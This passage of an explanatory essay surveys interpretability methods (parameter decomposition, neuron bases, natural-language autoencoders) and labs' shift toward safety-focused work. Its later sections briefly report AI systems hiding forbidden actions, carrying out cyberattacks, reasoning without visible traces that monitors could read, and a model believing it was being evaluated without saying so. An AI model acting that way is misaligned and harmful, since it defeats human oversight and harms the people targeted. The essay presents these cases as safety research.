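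The search for damaging combinations also succeeds if it runs for long enough. KL divergence measures how much two sets of predictions differ, and is 0 if they are identical. The divergence between the output and the original model's is 0.83 after 20 steps and 25 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance to such searches isn't necessarily desirable, but this leaves it unclear how much resistance a real mechanism should have.

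### Whether granularity returns

Parameter decomposition makes the number of units in use depend less on the number available, but other settings still affect how finely it divides the model. One is the weight of a penalty on subcomponents that matter often. If a subcomponent matters fully at *N* positions in a batch, its penalty is proportional to *N* log₂(1 + *N*). Splitting it into two that each matter at half of those positions leaves the number of active parts unchanged but lowers the penalty by about *N*. Training therefore favours any split that passes the removal test, and how strongly depends on the penalty's weight. Bushnaq and colleagues introduced the penalty after seeing some subcomponents take part in two unrelated computations, and they aren't confident that it is the best choice.

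Choosing units also requires deciding what to group together. Each subcomponent is a rank-one matrix belonging to a single weight matrix, while a mechanism may need several subcomponents across several layers. The full method therefore includes a clustering step, with a setting that controls how readily subcomponents are merged. The researchers rarely used this step because the subcomponents usually made sense individually, but this leaves open whether subcomponents or clusters are the basic units.

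Continuous features also remain a problem for uniqueness. If the inputs in the plane example were spread evenly around a circle, the method would return two parts, but their directions would be arbitrary.

*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) treats this lack of uniqueness as a reason to combine the two approaches. Its method decomposes activations and weights together, tying each part of the weights to the activation features it reads or writes. It works on Qwen-3-8B, which is more than a hundred times larger than the model above. The link to activations narrows the possible decompositions and gives each part a readable meaning. But researchers still have to choose the activation features, so they may well face the question of dictionary size again.

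### Neurons again

Using neurons as units avoids the choice, because the network already has a fixed number of them. Most researchers abandoned neurons as units because so many seemed to respond to unrelated things. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from Goodfire, that abandoning them was largely a mistake. Preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B suggest that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and only 2–4% remain unexplained.

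On this account, most neurons that seem to respond to a confusing mix of inputs started by detecting one pattern and then expanded to related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the original letters. Someone who saw only the final neuron might think its triggers were unrelated.

That neuron could be counted as one unit or three. Cammarata accepts that the percentages depend on what counts as one unit, but doesn't think this matters much. Cammarata also trained versions of an image model across a 300-fold range of sizes. The neurons were interpretable at every size, but those in smaller networks covered broader concepts. A single car neuron in a small network became many neurons for particular kinds of car in a larger one. This resembles feature splitting, except that the network's designer chose the number of units,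 not the person interpreting it. That is an advantage for someone studying one particular model, but it isn't evidence that neurons are atomic. The attention computation that spans several heads shows that the parts built into a model can differ from the parts that carry out a function.

Neurons may be useful without being canonical. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) selected neurons by what makes them fire and what they add to the output. These neurons mostly beat simple keyword and similarity searches at spotting harmful text, though, as with SAEs, a classifier trained on labelled data usually did better. The neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, and using them requires neither labels nor a dictionary.

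### Giving up complete decomposition

Another response is to stop trying to divide the whole model into units. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team described such a change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a post by Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and six colleagues. The team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to working directly on problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI, using experiments to measure progress.

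Anthropic's team, which published much of the early work on SAEs, announced a similar change a year later. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team's main aim had been to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. It now prioritizes work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and research that describes models at different levels of abstraction.

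Most of the stated reasons concern what safety work needs now. The team increasingly has to explain misaligned behaviour, catch it as it happens and predict how training will affect it. Lindsey also expects that monitoring models by reading what they write will become harder. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less informative for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Another reason is the need to investigate real incidents, including cyberattacks by AI systems on real people and systems and attempts to hide forbidden actions. These investigations often depend on finding out what a model was representing when it acted.

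Lindsey adds that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proven difficult, while translating its internal activity into text is proving tractable. That difficulty is much broader than choosing a dictionary size, so the change of priorities isn't evidence for or against canonical units.

With this approach, an investigator can often answer a specific question without a full inventory of features. To find out whether a model suspected it was being tested, they need a reliable sign of that suspicion, but the sign doesn't have to be atomic. However, they can't rule out other problems this way. A monitor for suspicion of testing won't reveal a problem that nobody has thought to look for, and researchers wanted a complete list of features partly to find such problems.

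Translating activations into text may recover some of this breadth. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) uses two copies of a language model. The first describes an activation in writing, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, as in an SAE, but ordinary sentences replace the latents. Nobody has to fix a list of units beforehand, so a description can mention Einstein, only a German physicist, or both.

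During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so. On a test where AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents with these descriptions did better than the baselines and could succeed even without the model's training data.

Sentences are easier to read than latents but harder to check. A latent fires on a definite set of texts, which anyone can collect and compare with its label. A written description may combine several claims, and a good reconstruction doesn't show that each of them is true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the training doesn't explicitly reward descriptions for being faithful to the model, so they confirmed their audit findings with other methods, including different interpretability techniques and changes to the prompts.
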